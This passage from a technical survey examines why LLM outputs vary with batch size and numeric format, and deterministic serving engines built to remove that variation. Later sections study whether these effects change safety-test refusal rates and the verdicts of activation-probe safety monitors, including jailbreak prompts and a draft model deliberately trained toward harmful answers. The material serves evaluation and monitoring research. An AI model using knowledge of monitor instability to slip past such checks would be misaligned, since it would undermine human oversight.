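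Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty independently measured how often positions flipped between batch sizes of 1 and 32, in a November 2026 paper mainly about training models to have wider margins. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.98 percent of positions flipped in BF16 and 0.14 to 0.19 percent in FP16. They also measured 1.04 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42 percent on Mistral-7B, but they loaded those models with 4-bit weights and regard the figures as only indicative.

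They also let a small model generate freely after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K. Of 256 answers, 53.8 percent differed between the two batch sizes, although the answers averaged only 119 tokens. A constant flip rate of about 0.65 percent per token would produce that share. That rate is well within the range that Chu and colleagues found on larger models.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* tested somewhat larger models. In its one-prompt batch test, Qwen3-8B gave two different answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 30 billion parameters, gave four. In five repetitions of the whole test, they gave one and two, respectively. The MoE model gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8 different answers, and the dense model Qwen3-14B gave two. These results show that a single comparison of this kind can be misleading, but they don't show that size or expert routing increases variation, because the test used only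 one prompt and the models differ in many ways.

Other serving conditions can affect answers as much as the batch does. In a test from the same book, switching Qwen3-8B between two libraries of attention kernels, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, changed 55 percent of 256 answers. Fewer than 1 percent changed between repeated runs with the same library. In another test on 1,000 questions, turning on prefix caching changed 47 percent of the answers. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on average, because about 1.5 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 1.4 percent went from wrong to right.

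Replacing the whole inference engine can change scores much more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several engines running the same models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five engines, and that some of the differences came from the engines' default settings. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of rounding alone, since it includes differences that can be removed by correcting those settings.

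### Applying these results to a provider's servers

These experiments suggest that the underlying variation in probabilities doesn't depend much on the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that their probabilities varied by similar amounts. There is no obvious reason why a provider's larger models would be exempt.

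The flip rates themselves don't carry over from small open models to commercial endpoints, even as upper or lower limits. A provider may split a much larger model across many GPUs, use 8-bit formats or route tokens to experts, any of which could raise the rate. It could also use batch-invariant kernels, which would lower it. Training also affects the rate. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are the same size and from the same family, but their rates on MATH500 were 0.67 and 1.16 percent. Yuan and colleagues also caution that they did not experiment at scale with models above 70 billion parameters.

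*Beyond Reproducibility* suggests that if two models undergo similar disturbances, the one with more tokens of middling probability should vary more. A researcher could count these tokens in a single run on any service that returns log probabilities. The count would show which prompts are most likely to give unstable answers, but calculating a flip rate would also require knowing how large the disturbances are on that provider's machines.

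## Engines rebuilt to give identical output

If answers vary because the arithmetic depends on the batch, removing that dependence should stop the variation. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with its Feynman experiment on Qwen3-235B. With ordinary kernels, the 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs chosen at random had less than an 8 percent chance of matching.

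The first divergence, between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", explains little of this variety. Only 8 runs produced "New York City", so they account for at most 8 of the 80 texts. The remaining texts, at least 72, came from runs that produced "Queens" and diverged later.

The company then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 answers were identical. If the runs were independent, the true rate of deviating answers could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. The company does not report the batch sizes in either series, and the answers would also match if the batch stayed constant. Later tests deliberately varied the batch and also produced identical answers. Because the company replaced all the relevant kernels at once, its experiment does not show which operation caused most of the variation.

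### How the new kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel adds up one request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. LayerCast instead lets the order vary but makes the rounding finer.

The fix for normalization is to assign each token's vector to a single core at every batch size. Some cores are then idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one kernel configuration for all shapes, with one tile size, one tensor-core instruction and no split-K. The company measured a performance loss of about 20 percent against NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, with the largest loss at very small batch sizes. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss with the same kernels. On one of Llama-3.1-8B's multiplications, cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194,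 63 percent lower. They attribute the gap to the kernel's lack of split-K and of features that newer GPUs offer.

Attention needed two repairs. The kernel described earlier handled 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones separately, so it used five blocks when 128 tokens need only four. One repair was to write the new keys and values into the KV cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the 128 tokens always have the same layout, however many of them the engine had already processed.

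The other repair changes how the kernel splits a long text among cores. Suppose the model is processing token 1,000, which attends to 1,000 keys. A standard kernel calculates how many pieces it needs and makes them equal in size. The new kernel fixes the size of each piece, at 256 keys in this example, and lets the number of pieces vary.

| How the engine processes token 1,000 | Equal pieces | Pieces of 256 |
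|---|---|---|
| Alone, split four ways | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| Alone, split two ways because the server is busy | 500, 500 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| As part of a 1,200-token prompt, split four ways | 300, 300, 300, 100 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

Using four pieces every time is not enough, as the last row shows. The kernel divides all 1,200 keys into pieces of 300, but token 1,000 can only use the keys up to its own position, so its last piece has 100. If the piece size is fixed instead, the boundaries stay in the same places.

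To measure how much determinism slows vLLM, Thinking Machines Lab ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU and requested 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard version. The company had put little effort into speed and attributes much of the slowdown to an attention library that vLLM had not yet optimized.

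### The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM

Twelve days later, in September 2025, the SGLang team released a deterministic mode built on these kernels. The announcement, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, describes two further changes that a working engine needed.

SGLang's deterministic mode changes chunked prefill so that prompts are cut only at the boundaries between the pieces the attention kernel works in. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the server reads at most 8,192 tokens per pass, and the kernel works in pieces of 2,048. The standard scheduler fills the pass with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece. If the first prompt had been shorter, the cut would have come later. The deterministic mode takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt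 and leaves the rest for the next pass.

The other change makes random sampling repeatable. The usual PyTorch function can give a request different random numbers when its batch changes. SGLang instead computes a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token $i$ from the request's own seed, turns it into what statisticians call Gumbel noise, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right) \qquad\qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

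Over many seeds, this rule selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Given the same seed and logits, it always selects the same token.

The team tested Qwen3-8B with three attention libraries and counted the distinct outputs in 50 trials. One test ran a single prompt in batches of different sizes. Another randomly batched prompts of different lengths, all taken from the start of one long text. The table shows the counts in ordinary mode.

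| Test | FlashInfer | FlashAttention 3 | Triton |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, varying batch size | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Opening of 1 token | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Opening of 511 tokens | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Opening of 2,048 tokens | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| Opening of 4,097 tokens | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In deterministic mode, every count was 1, as it was in a further test that mixed short and long prompts. The team varied the batch on purpose, so this is better evidence than the Feynman experiment that the new arithmetic, rather than a steady load, removed the variation.

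The slowdown varied with the workload. Across three sizes of job with 256 requests each, the deterministic mode took 24 to 46 percent longer with FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3, or 34 percent on average, and 45 to 55 percent longer with Triton. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The first release supported only dense models, on one or two GPUs. Larger groups of GPUs needed a new way of adding their partial results. Prefix caching worked only with FlashAttention 3.

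Both engines have since improved. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of a 2026 version of SGLang and of vLLM 0.26.0 on four H100 GPUs, using the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense model Llama-3.1-70B. They ran a request in a reference batch, then changed the other requests in the batch, its position or the share of its prompt that came from the cache, and compared the exact log probabilities of its first 16 tokens. Both modes passed every applicable case with both models. The engines' standard settings failed between 2 and 19 of up to 26 cases. Operators can turn on either mode with a single setting, although vLLM's documentation still listed its mode as a beta feature in October 2026.

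A longer test used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems at three levels of load. With SGLang's standard settings, the text changed between loads on 790 problems for the MoE model and 484 for the dense model, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16, respectively. In deterministic mode, no text changed.

The modes achieve this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. They do not split the attention computation among cores, they use a single configuration for the experts, and they add the GPUs' partial results in a fixed tree order. *CoRun* also ran vLLM's mode on two much larger MoE models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, but measured its speed there without checking its output.

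SGLang's deterministic mode failed one check by Xin and colleagues, who sampled answers with a fixed seed at temperature 1 while other requests ran in the same batch. The seeded answer changed in all 20 cases when one of those requests used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, but stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. A researcher who shares a server therefore cannot rely on the seed unless everyone samples the same way.

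Reinforcement learning is a major reason for this work, because it requires the serving engine and the training software to produce matching results. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an uncorrected mismatch between the two made the model's reward collapse partway through training, while a run in which they matched bit for bit trained smoothly. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model and training recipe.

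### Verifying tokens after the fact

A deterministic mode slows every request in the batch, including those that don't need identical output. Gond and colleagues found that eleven ordinary requests to Llama-3.1-8B together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed identical output, the whole batch had to use SGLang's slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

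Their system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output. It relies on most kernels treating every row in a batch alike as long as the batch size stays the same. The procedure has four steps.

1. The engine processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts, so other traffic cannot affect the first token.
2. It generates the next tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch the traffic creates, but does not yet send them to the user.
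3. After a set number of tokens, the same model processes them again in one pass of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few.
4. The engine compares the two results. It keeps the tokens that match, adds the checking pass's own next token, and discards the rest.

Suppose the confirmed text ends in "born in" and the fast pass continues with "New York City". If the checking pass produces "Queens" after "in", the engine discards all three words, writes "Queens" and continues from there. If the two passes match on every token, the engine keeps them all and adds one more. Either way, the text grows by at least one token. The engine also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the checking pass, because small differences in them could affect later tokens.

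The checking pass therefore chooses every token the user receives, using confirmed text and a batch of constant size. Other users' traffic can change how often the engine has to roll back, but not the final text.

Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU poorly and takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 when checking 512 at a time. But the engine discards everything after a mismatch, so larger checks mean generating more tokens again. It had to regenerate about 7 percent of tokens with 32 per check and 46 percent with 256. LLM-42 avoids most of the slow checking and the regeneration by checking short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

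With LLM-42, the batch of eleven produced 911 tokens per second, only slightly below the normal rate. The team measured speed only on Llama-3.1-8B, but also tested the output on three Qwen models, including one MoE model, using up to four GPUs. The prototype briefly pauses all requests during each check and cannot reuse stored prefixes or work with speculative decoding.

Xin and colleagues, who built a competing system, later adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, whose deterministic mode had become faster. In their tests under live traffic, LLM-42 had lower latency than SGLang's mode when up to 10 percent of requests needed identical output, but higher latency when half or more did. Their adaptation failed one of the checks they had set in advance by 44 percent. They traced the failure to the faster SGLang mode, which was the check's baseline, and replaced the check after seeing the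 data. In a direct comparison, the adapted version's throughput was within 2 percent of the original's.

#### Checking only the close calls

Chu and colleagues reasoned that most of LLM-42's checks are unnecessary, since batching rarely changes a token that leads by a wide margin. Their system, MarginGate, measures the margin after each step and keeps the token if the margin is above a threshold. Otherwise, a deterministic pass recomputes that step. If the recomputed token is different, the engine uses it and replaces the keys and values at that position.

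The threshold is different for each model. The team tried several values on MATH500 problems and chose the smallest at which every answer matched a deterministic reference run. The table shows the results for batches of eight, and its last two columns give the extra time compared with ordinary BF16.

| Model | Threshold | Tokens rechecked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
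| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

The method saved a lot of time on three of the models and almost none on Qwen2.5-7B. On the reasoning model, it was slower than checking every token. Part of the extra time comes from the prototype, which restarts generation after each correction because the engine cannot overwrite a single position. Larger batches also reduce the benefit. With 64 requests, the extra time for Llama-3.1-8B rose to 73.6 percent.

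MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's because it depends on a threshold that worked in a sample. The largest logit change the team measured for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, and the bound described earlier requires a threshold of twice that, or about 1.8. Yet 1.7 percent of answers still differed from the reference at a threshold of 2, presumably because later text contained larger changes than the sample. The published percentages all fit a test of 120 answers, in which case a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 percent. The team also timed the same thresholds on three other datasets but did not report rates of identical output in that comparison.

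Here too, near-ties do not explain all of the reasoning model's flips. Its answers still differed in 2.5 percent of cases at a threshold of 8, although a lead of 8 makes the top token about 3,000 times as probable as the next.

### Keeping the batch shape constant

*CoRun* avoids both new kernels and later corrections by always giving the kernels a batch of the same shape. Its scheduler processes each prompt alone, so the shape depends only on that prompt. For generation, it pads the batch to a fixed size, 256 in the tests. If 31 requests are active, the other 225 rows contain dummy tokens. A request can then move to another row without changing its result, except in two operations. These are attention, where CoRun turns off splitting during generation, and the addition of partial results across GPUs, which CoRun makes follow a fixed tree. It also ties each random number sequence to a request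 rather than a row.

The paper proves by induction that these measures give identical text, provided that the kernels behave as described. It is less obvious that they do in an MoE model, because padding fixes the number of tokens in the batch but not how many go to each expert. The paper says that all its kernels meet the condition, but its list of kernel properties omits the experts' multiplication. Xin and colleagues provide some support for the claim, having found that 18 configurations of this multiplication gave exactly the same bits on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they warn that such agreement can disappear on another setup. The direct evidence for CoRun is the 8-token vLLM test described earlier, which it passed on Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3, but which is too short to show much about long answers.

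CoRun produced between 15 and 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. In one run with 300 requests to Qwen3-235B, the standard engine finished in 37 seconds and the deterministic mode in about 124. CoRun processed prompts one at a time for the first 30 seconds, then generated tokens at up to 83 percent of the standard engine's peak rate. It suits large jobs that keep most rows busy. With a single active request and more than 64 rows, it was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode because nearly all its computation was on dummy tokens.

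### Fixing the choice of kernel

Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, starts from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant if the engine always runs them with the same settings. But the engine chooses those settings based on the batch. The attention library sets the number of pieces to use, the expert layers look up a configuration by the number of tokens, and the method for adding results across GPUs depends on the amount of data.

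To use Detent, an engineer first writes these rules as a small program and marks which inputs depend on the batch. A solver traces how those inputs affect the final choices and finds the fewest values that must be held constant to prevent this. For attention on Llama-3.1-70B, the program contained 8,076 values and made 26 choices, only 3 of which depended on the batch. A tuner then tries different constants on a sample of the expected traffic and keeps the fastest. Tuning took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. The server runs with the chosen constants. If they are not valid for a batch, the engine stops with an error instead of switching to another kernel.

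The solver cannot make a kernel batch-invariant, so the guarantee also depends on the kernels the engineer supplies. Detent passed the tests described above with both models and both engines on four GPUs. It also passed on eight other setups, including one with eight GPUs, and on a newer B200 GPU. Its typical latency per token was 8 to 11 percent higher than the standard engine's, and its accuracy on GSM8K was statistically indistinguishable from SGLang's deterministic mode.

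This speed depends on how well the constants suit the traffic. When Xin and colleagues served long documents with constants tuned for short chats, one workload took more than four times as long as with the right ones. An operator can retune the constants, but this can change the order of additions and therefore the text. Reproducing an answer therefore requires the same constants as well as the same engine.

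### Training the model to have wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty left the engine unchanged and trained the model to have fewer near-ties. Their fine-tuning adds a penalty to the usual training loss $L_{CE}$, which rewards correct predictions:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; m - (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})\right)$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the model's two highest logits, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $m$ is the desired margin. They measured how much batching changes the margin and set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of that change. If that percentile is 0.25, $m$ is 0.5. A token that leads by 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.3, and one that leads by 3 gets none.

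On GSM8K, the penalty reduced token flips by 35 percent. The share of answers that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The method adds no overhead once the model is in use, but it does not guarantee identical output. The remaining flips had the same median margin as before, 0.125, because training made near-ties rarer but did not change what happens when one occurs.

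This student report from Taylor's University in Malaysia uses careful methods on a small scale. Its control runs rule out ordinary run-to-run variation, and it lists seven hypotheses that failed, including a test for predicting which models would benefit that was right for six models and wrong for the seventh. However, memory limits restricted the training experiments to very small models, with at most about half a billion parameters. Each experiment yielded only around 100 flips, too few for differences of 20 to 30 percent to be significant on their own, as the report points out. The 35 percent reduction is therefore promising but uncertain, and it may not carry over to a large model.

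Fine-tuning also changes the weights. A provider could use it to make a future model more stable, but it cannot help anyone reproduce an answer from an existing snapshot.

### Why the reported slowdowns differ

Early reports found that deterministic modes took roughly a third to two thirds more time than standard ones. Xin and colleagues later measured latencies per token of 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard engine's for SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. The higher figures reflect different tests, not a slowdown in the modes. The table shows how much the tests differed and gives all results as multiples of the standard engine's time.

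| Test | Mode | Setup | Measure | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Modified vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Total time for 1,000 answers | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Total time for 256 requests | 1.34 on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | Total time for 4,096 requests | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | Median latency, live traffic | 2.2 to 3.7 |
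| Xin and colleagues | Newer SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | Median latency, live traffic | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Xin and colleagues | Newer SGLang | 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | Latency per token | 1.59 to 6.34 |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM 0.26.0 | 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | Latency per token | 2.83 to 10.3 |

SGLang's mode seems to have become faster on one GPU. Xin and colleagues found that it ran 1.76 times as fast in the version they used as in the one Gond and colleagues had used, though a faster type of H100 may explain part of the difference between the two latency results.

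The high figures come from tests with several GPUs, where the modes also use a slower method to combine partial results. Even there, a single generation step in SGLang's deterministic mode took only 1.36 to 2 times as long as normal. Much of the remaining slowdown comes from requests waiting in queues. If a server can handle 10 requests per second normally but only 7 in deterministic mode, and 8 arrive every second, it keeps up in normal mode but falls behind by one request per second in deterministic mode, leaving 600 waiting after ten minutes. The measured slowdown therefore depends mainly on how long the test lasts. Xin and colleagues confirm that their most extreme comparisons come from runs in which the queue kept growing. When they reduced the traffic to what each system could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report.

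For a researcher running a fixed set of prompts overnight, total time, which depends on throughput, matters more than latency under live traffic. In Xin and colleagues' figures, the newer SGLang mode reduced throughput by only about 14 to 17 percent with Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU. Larger models on several GPUs would probably lose more. The high figures matter to a company that has to answer users quickly at peak times.

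### What identical output depends on

These engines make the answer $y = F(x, B, v)$ independent of the other requests $B$ but not of the hardware and software $v$. *CoRun* states that identical output requires the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs. The other systems have the same requirements.

Detent also needs the same tuned constants, and CoRun needs the same padded batch size. Xin and colleagues warn that dynamic FP8 quantization with one scale for the whole batch would break the guarantee. They also describe a method called TBIK, which arranges all additions in a single tree that stays the same however many GPUs share the model. A researcher with two GPUs could then reproduce an answer from a server with eight of the same type.

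Two deterministic engines can still give different outputs for the same prompt if their kernels differ, as those of SGLang's mode and Detent do. At a near-tie like the one in the Feynman prompt, one server might always write "Queens" and another always "New York City", and neither answer would be the only correct one.

None of the provider documents discussed earlier promises identical output, though Cohere's seed comes closest. A smaller provider or a private contract might still offer it. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was largely limited to debugging and verification, and suggested that the cost of building and maintaining the kernels might be the reason. According to *CoRun*, DeepSeek's developers use deterministic execution in DeepSeek-V4 for debugging, stability analysis and reproducible training after the initial stage. Customers of DeepSeek's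 service may still get varying answers. For now, the dependable way to get identical answers is to run an open-weight model on one's own or rented GPUs with one of these modes turned on.

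## Tests of whether serving conditions change safety scores

Someone who cannot use a deterministic engine has to judge whether variation in the outputs affects a safety result. A typical safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests, labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and reports the percentages. Two answers can share almost no words and still both be refusals. A rounding difference therefore affects the test results only if it changes a label, and the percentages change only if the label changes do not cancel out.

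### How a rate stays steady while answers change

Suppose a researcher runs the same $N$ prompts under two serving conditions, such as batch sizes of 1 and 32. Let $b$ be the number of prompts the model refuses only under the first condition, and $c$ the number it refuses only under the second. Then

$$\text{share of labels that flip} = \frac{b + c}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{change in the refusal rate} = \frac{c - b}{N}$$

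If 30 of 1,000 prompts change from refusal to non-refusal ($b = 30$) and 28 change the other way ($c = 28$), 5.8 percent of the labels flip, but the refusal rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use these counts to test whether a change meant to speed up a model has made it less accurate. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the change in the rate averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/N}$, where $p$ is the share of labels that flip. This standard deviation is 0.76 points in the example. Their test uses only the prompts whose labels flip and checks whether the flips are as balanced as tosses of a fair coin. A split of 30 to 28 is consistent with chance, but chance would produce a split of 40 to 18 or worse in that direction only about 3 times in 1,000.

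Treating the two runs as separate samples overestimates the noise, because both runs use the same prompts. For a model with 50 percent accuracy and 10 percent of answers flipping between runs, the estimated error would be about 2.2 times too large, which could hide a real decline. The paired test detected a drop of only 0.79 points after the KV cache and attention of Llama-3.1-8B were quantized.

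There is no obvious reason for rounding at a near-tie to cause more flips in one direction than the other, but the choice of prompts can make the measured flips one-sided. If a researcher keeps only the prompts that the model refused in a first run, every flip in the second run is a change to compliance. The model then seems to have become less safe, even though just as many of the excluded prompts may have changed from compliance to refusal.

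### Batch size and refusals

Kadadekar, an independent researcher, applied paired comparisons to refusals in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (May 2026), which combines four studies at temperature zero. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk the model out of its refusals) and questions that test for social bias. Control prompts, which tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, are needed to tell whether batching affects safety in particular or all answers alike.

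Study A covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, batch sizes from 1 to 32 and 31,410 scored answers. Safety labels changed in 0.51 percent of cases and control labels in 0.14 percent. Kadadekar checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring software errors, such as counting a change when the model refused both times but in different words. He estimates the true rate at about 0.16 percent, or one case in 600.

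That is close to the uncorrected rate for the control prompts, so most of the apparent excess of safety flips may have come from the scoring. Software reads the letter of a multiple-choice answer more reliably than it recognizes a refusal. The correction is uncertain because only one person reviewed the cases, and he looked only at apparent changes. His review could therefore lower the estimate but could not find flips that the software had missed.

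Study B extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the excess disappeared, with safety labels flipping 0.94 times as often as control labels. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models. The type of alignment training did not predict which models had higher rates, though 15 models are too few to rule out a weak link. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text in any way, with a correlation of 0.909. Some correlation is expected, because a label can flip only if the text changes. The measure is still useful because researchers can count changed texts without scoring them.

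Study B identified flips using automated scoring that nobody checked by hand. If the same share of them were mistakes as in Study A, the highest flip rate would be about 0.6 percent instead of 2.39 percent.

In Study C, Kadadekar varied the other requests in the batch, using vLLM with continuous batching. He found no overall effect across five kinds of batch and 14,250 records, but the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 points, about 30 times the rate he estimated in Study A. He could also confirm a shared batch in only 22.1 percent of cases, which would make a real effect harder to see.

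Of the 31 flips in Study C, 28 were in the unsafe direction. The flips came from three conditions with about ten each, and the same few prompts may have flipped in more than one condition, so the total may overstate the evidence. Study B had many more flips, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Together, the two studies give no good reason to expect batching to make models less safe in general.

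In Study D, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases whose labels had changed in Study A, this time on an H100 GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, 25 texts and 22 labels changed, but with batch-invariant kernels, none did. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes. The rate of 22 in 55 does not show how common label changes are, because he chose cases whose labels had already changed once. The batch-invariant result does not show that the 22 were real changes in conduct, because identical text also prevents scoring mistakes that depend on wording.

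### Scoring errors that look like flips

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports much higher rates. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful prompts five times at temperature zero on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 4.9 and 12.0 percent of the prompts did not get the same label all five times. These rates are at least 30 times the rate Kadadekar estimated after his review.

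Much of the gap comes from how the two studies count changes. Larsen counts a prompt as changed if any of its five answers has a different label. He also uses a third label, for partial compliance, which gives answers another way to differ. His agreement scores imply that 1.4 to 3.3 percent of individual answers had a different label from the most common one for their prompt.

The kind of prompt also affects how often safety labels change. In a series that also included higher temperatures, 89 percent of the 112 requests for copyrighted text got unstable labels from Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. A test with many borderline requests will therefore show more label changes than one with only blatant requests, even on the same server.

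Scoring accounts for some of the rest. Larsen used another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge, and found that at least 9 of the 81 changed prompts for Qwen 2.5 were due to the judge alone. A second judge, a Llama model, agreed with the first on 89.1 percent of answers, but both judges label most answers as refusals, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

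A researcher can measure this error directly by having the judge label the same text several times and checking whether the labels differ. A judge can also be consistently wrong, as Kadadekar's scoring software was when it labeled reworded refusals, and a person has to read both answers to find such errors.

### Speculative decoding and number formats

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026), a second paper from June, tests whether letting a small draft model propose tokens changes how safely a larger model behaves. Kadadekar ran 953 prompts on three pairs of small models, with and without the draft model. Of the 2,859 pairs of answers, 267 (9.34 percent) differed in text. Only 10 (0.35 percent) differed in safety label, or about one for every 27 that differed in text, and one differed in its label on a control question.

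He also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, which cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 93 percent to 2 percent when run alone. Substituting it for the normal draft model changed no characters in 4,006 outputs, which is what should happen with speculative decoding at temperature zero.

Switching from FP16 to BF16 changed many more outputs. The paper's summary gives 36 to 53 percent as the share that changed, but its detailed results give almost the same figures as the share that stayed identical, which would mean that 47 to 64 percent changed, depending on the model pair. None of the nine refusal, jailbreak and truthfulness rates compared moved by more than 2.7 points.

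Kadadekar reports that all nine shifts passed an equivalence test. Such a test normally requires the 90 percent interval around each shift to stay within 3 points of zero. The largest shift cannot have passed the standard version, because it was only 0.3 points from that limit. An interval narrow enough to fit would require nearly 8,000 samples on one task even in the most favorable case, and each model pair had only 4,006 samples across all tasks.

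The observed rates stayed within 3 points, but the true shifts could be larger. In the main comparison, with and without a draft model, the smallest effect he could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points, depending on the model pair. His data are therefore not enough to support his suggestion that operators can skip a separate safety check before turning on speculative decoding at temperature zero. The two papers also use similar small models, prompts and automated scoring, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

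### Probes of a model's internal state

Some safety monitors are probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations rather than its text and return a verdict, such as whether a request is harmful. Developers usually train a probe under one serving setup and use it under another. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much the change in setup matters.

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in FP32, BF16 and FP16. He recorded activations at four depths in each model and four positions in the text: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. He trained 768 probes on activations from one setup and tested them on those from the others. In BF16, a different batch size typically shifted the activations by about 1 percent of their overall size. The shift was about an eighth as large in FP16 and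 close to zero in FP32.

The table compares verdicts on the same examples in two runs. Its middle columns separate examples whose tokens matched at every recorded position from those whose tokens differed at one or more.

| Position | Verdicts that changed | Where the tokens matched | Where the texts diverged | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
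| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the end of the prompt, both runs have processed the same text, and rounding alone almost never changes the probe's verdict. By the 20th generated token, the texts have diverged in a fifth of examples, and these account for about 96 percent of the changed verdicts. Verdicts therefore change mainly because the probe is applied to different text. In FP32, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons, and no texts diverged.

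The probes' verdicts were much more stable than the models' outputs. Changing the batch size in BF16 changed 0.14 percent of probe verdicts at the end of the prompt, but 2.1 percent of first generated tokens. A probe's score for two well-separated classes is usually far from the decision threshold, whereas the top candidates among a model's roughly 100,000 possible tokens often have nearly equal scores.

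The last column shows that flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out. At the 20th generated token, 6,671 verdicts changed from the first class to the second and 6,813 changed the other way. Accuracy therefore moved by only 0.31 points on average, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed.

One setup, Gemma-3-4B in FP16, failed because the model produced activations larger than FP16 can represent. Khatri excluded these runs from the results because 80 percent of their stored data were not valid numbers.

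This is also a single-author study, and its probes classified film reviews and spam messages rather than dangerous requests. Safety probes often must distinguish much more similar cases with very few false alarms. Their margins may be smaller, so Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to rounding. The batches were also small for a commercial server. The contrast between prompt and generated text should carry over better than the exact percentages, because it depends on whether the two runs process the same text. For a probe on generated text, a researcher can save the text and rerun the model on it under fixed conditions, which removes the main source of changed verdicts.

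### Two runs that ranked four models differently

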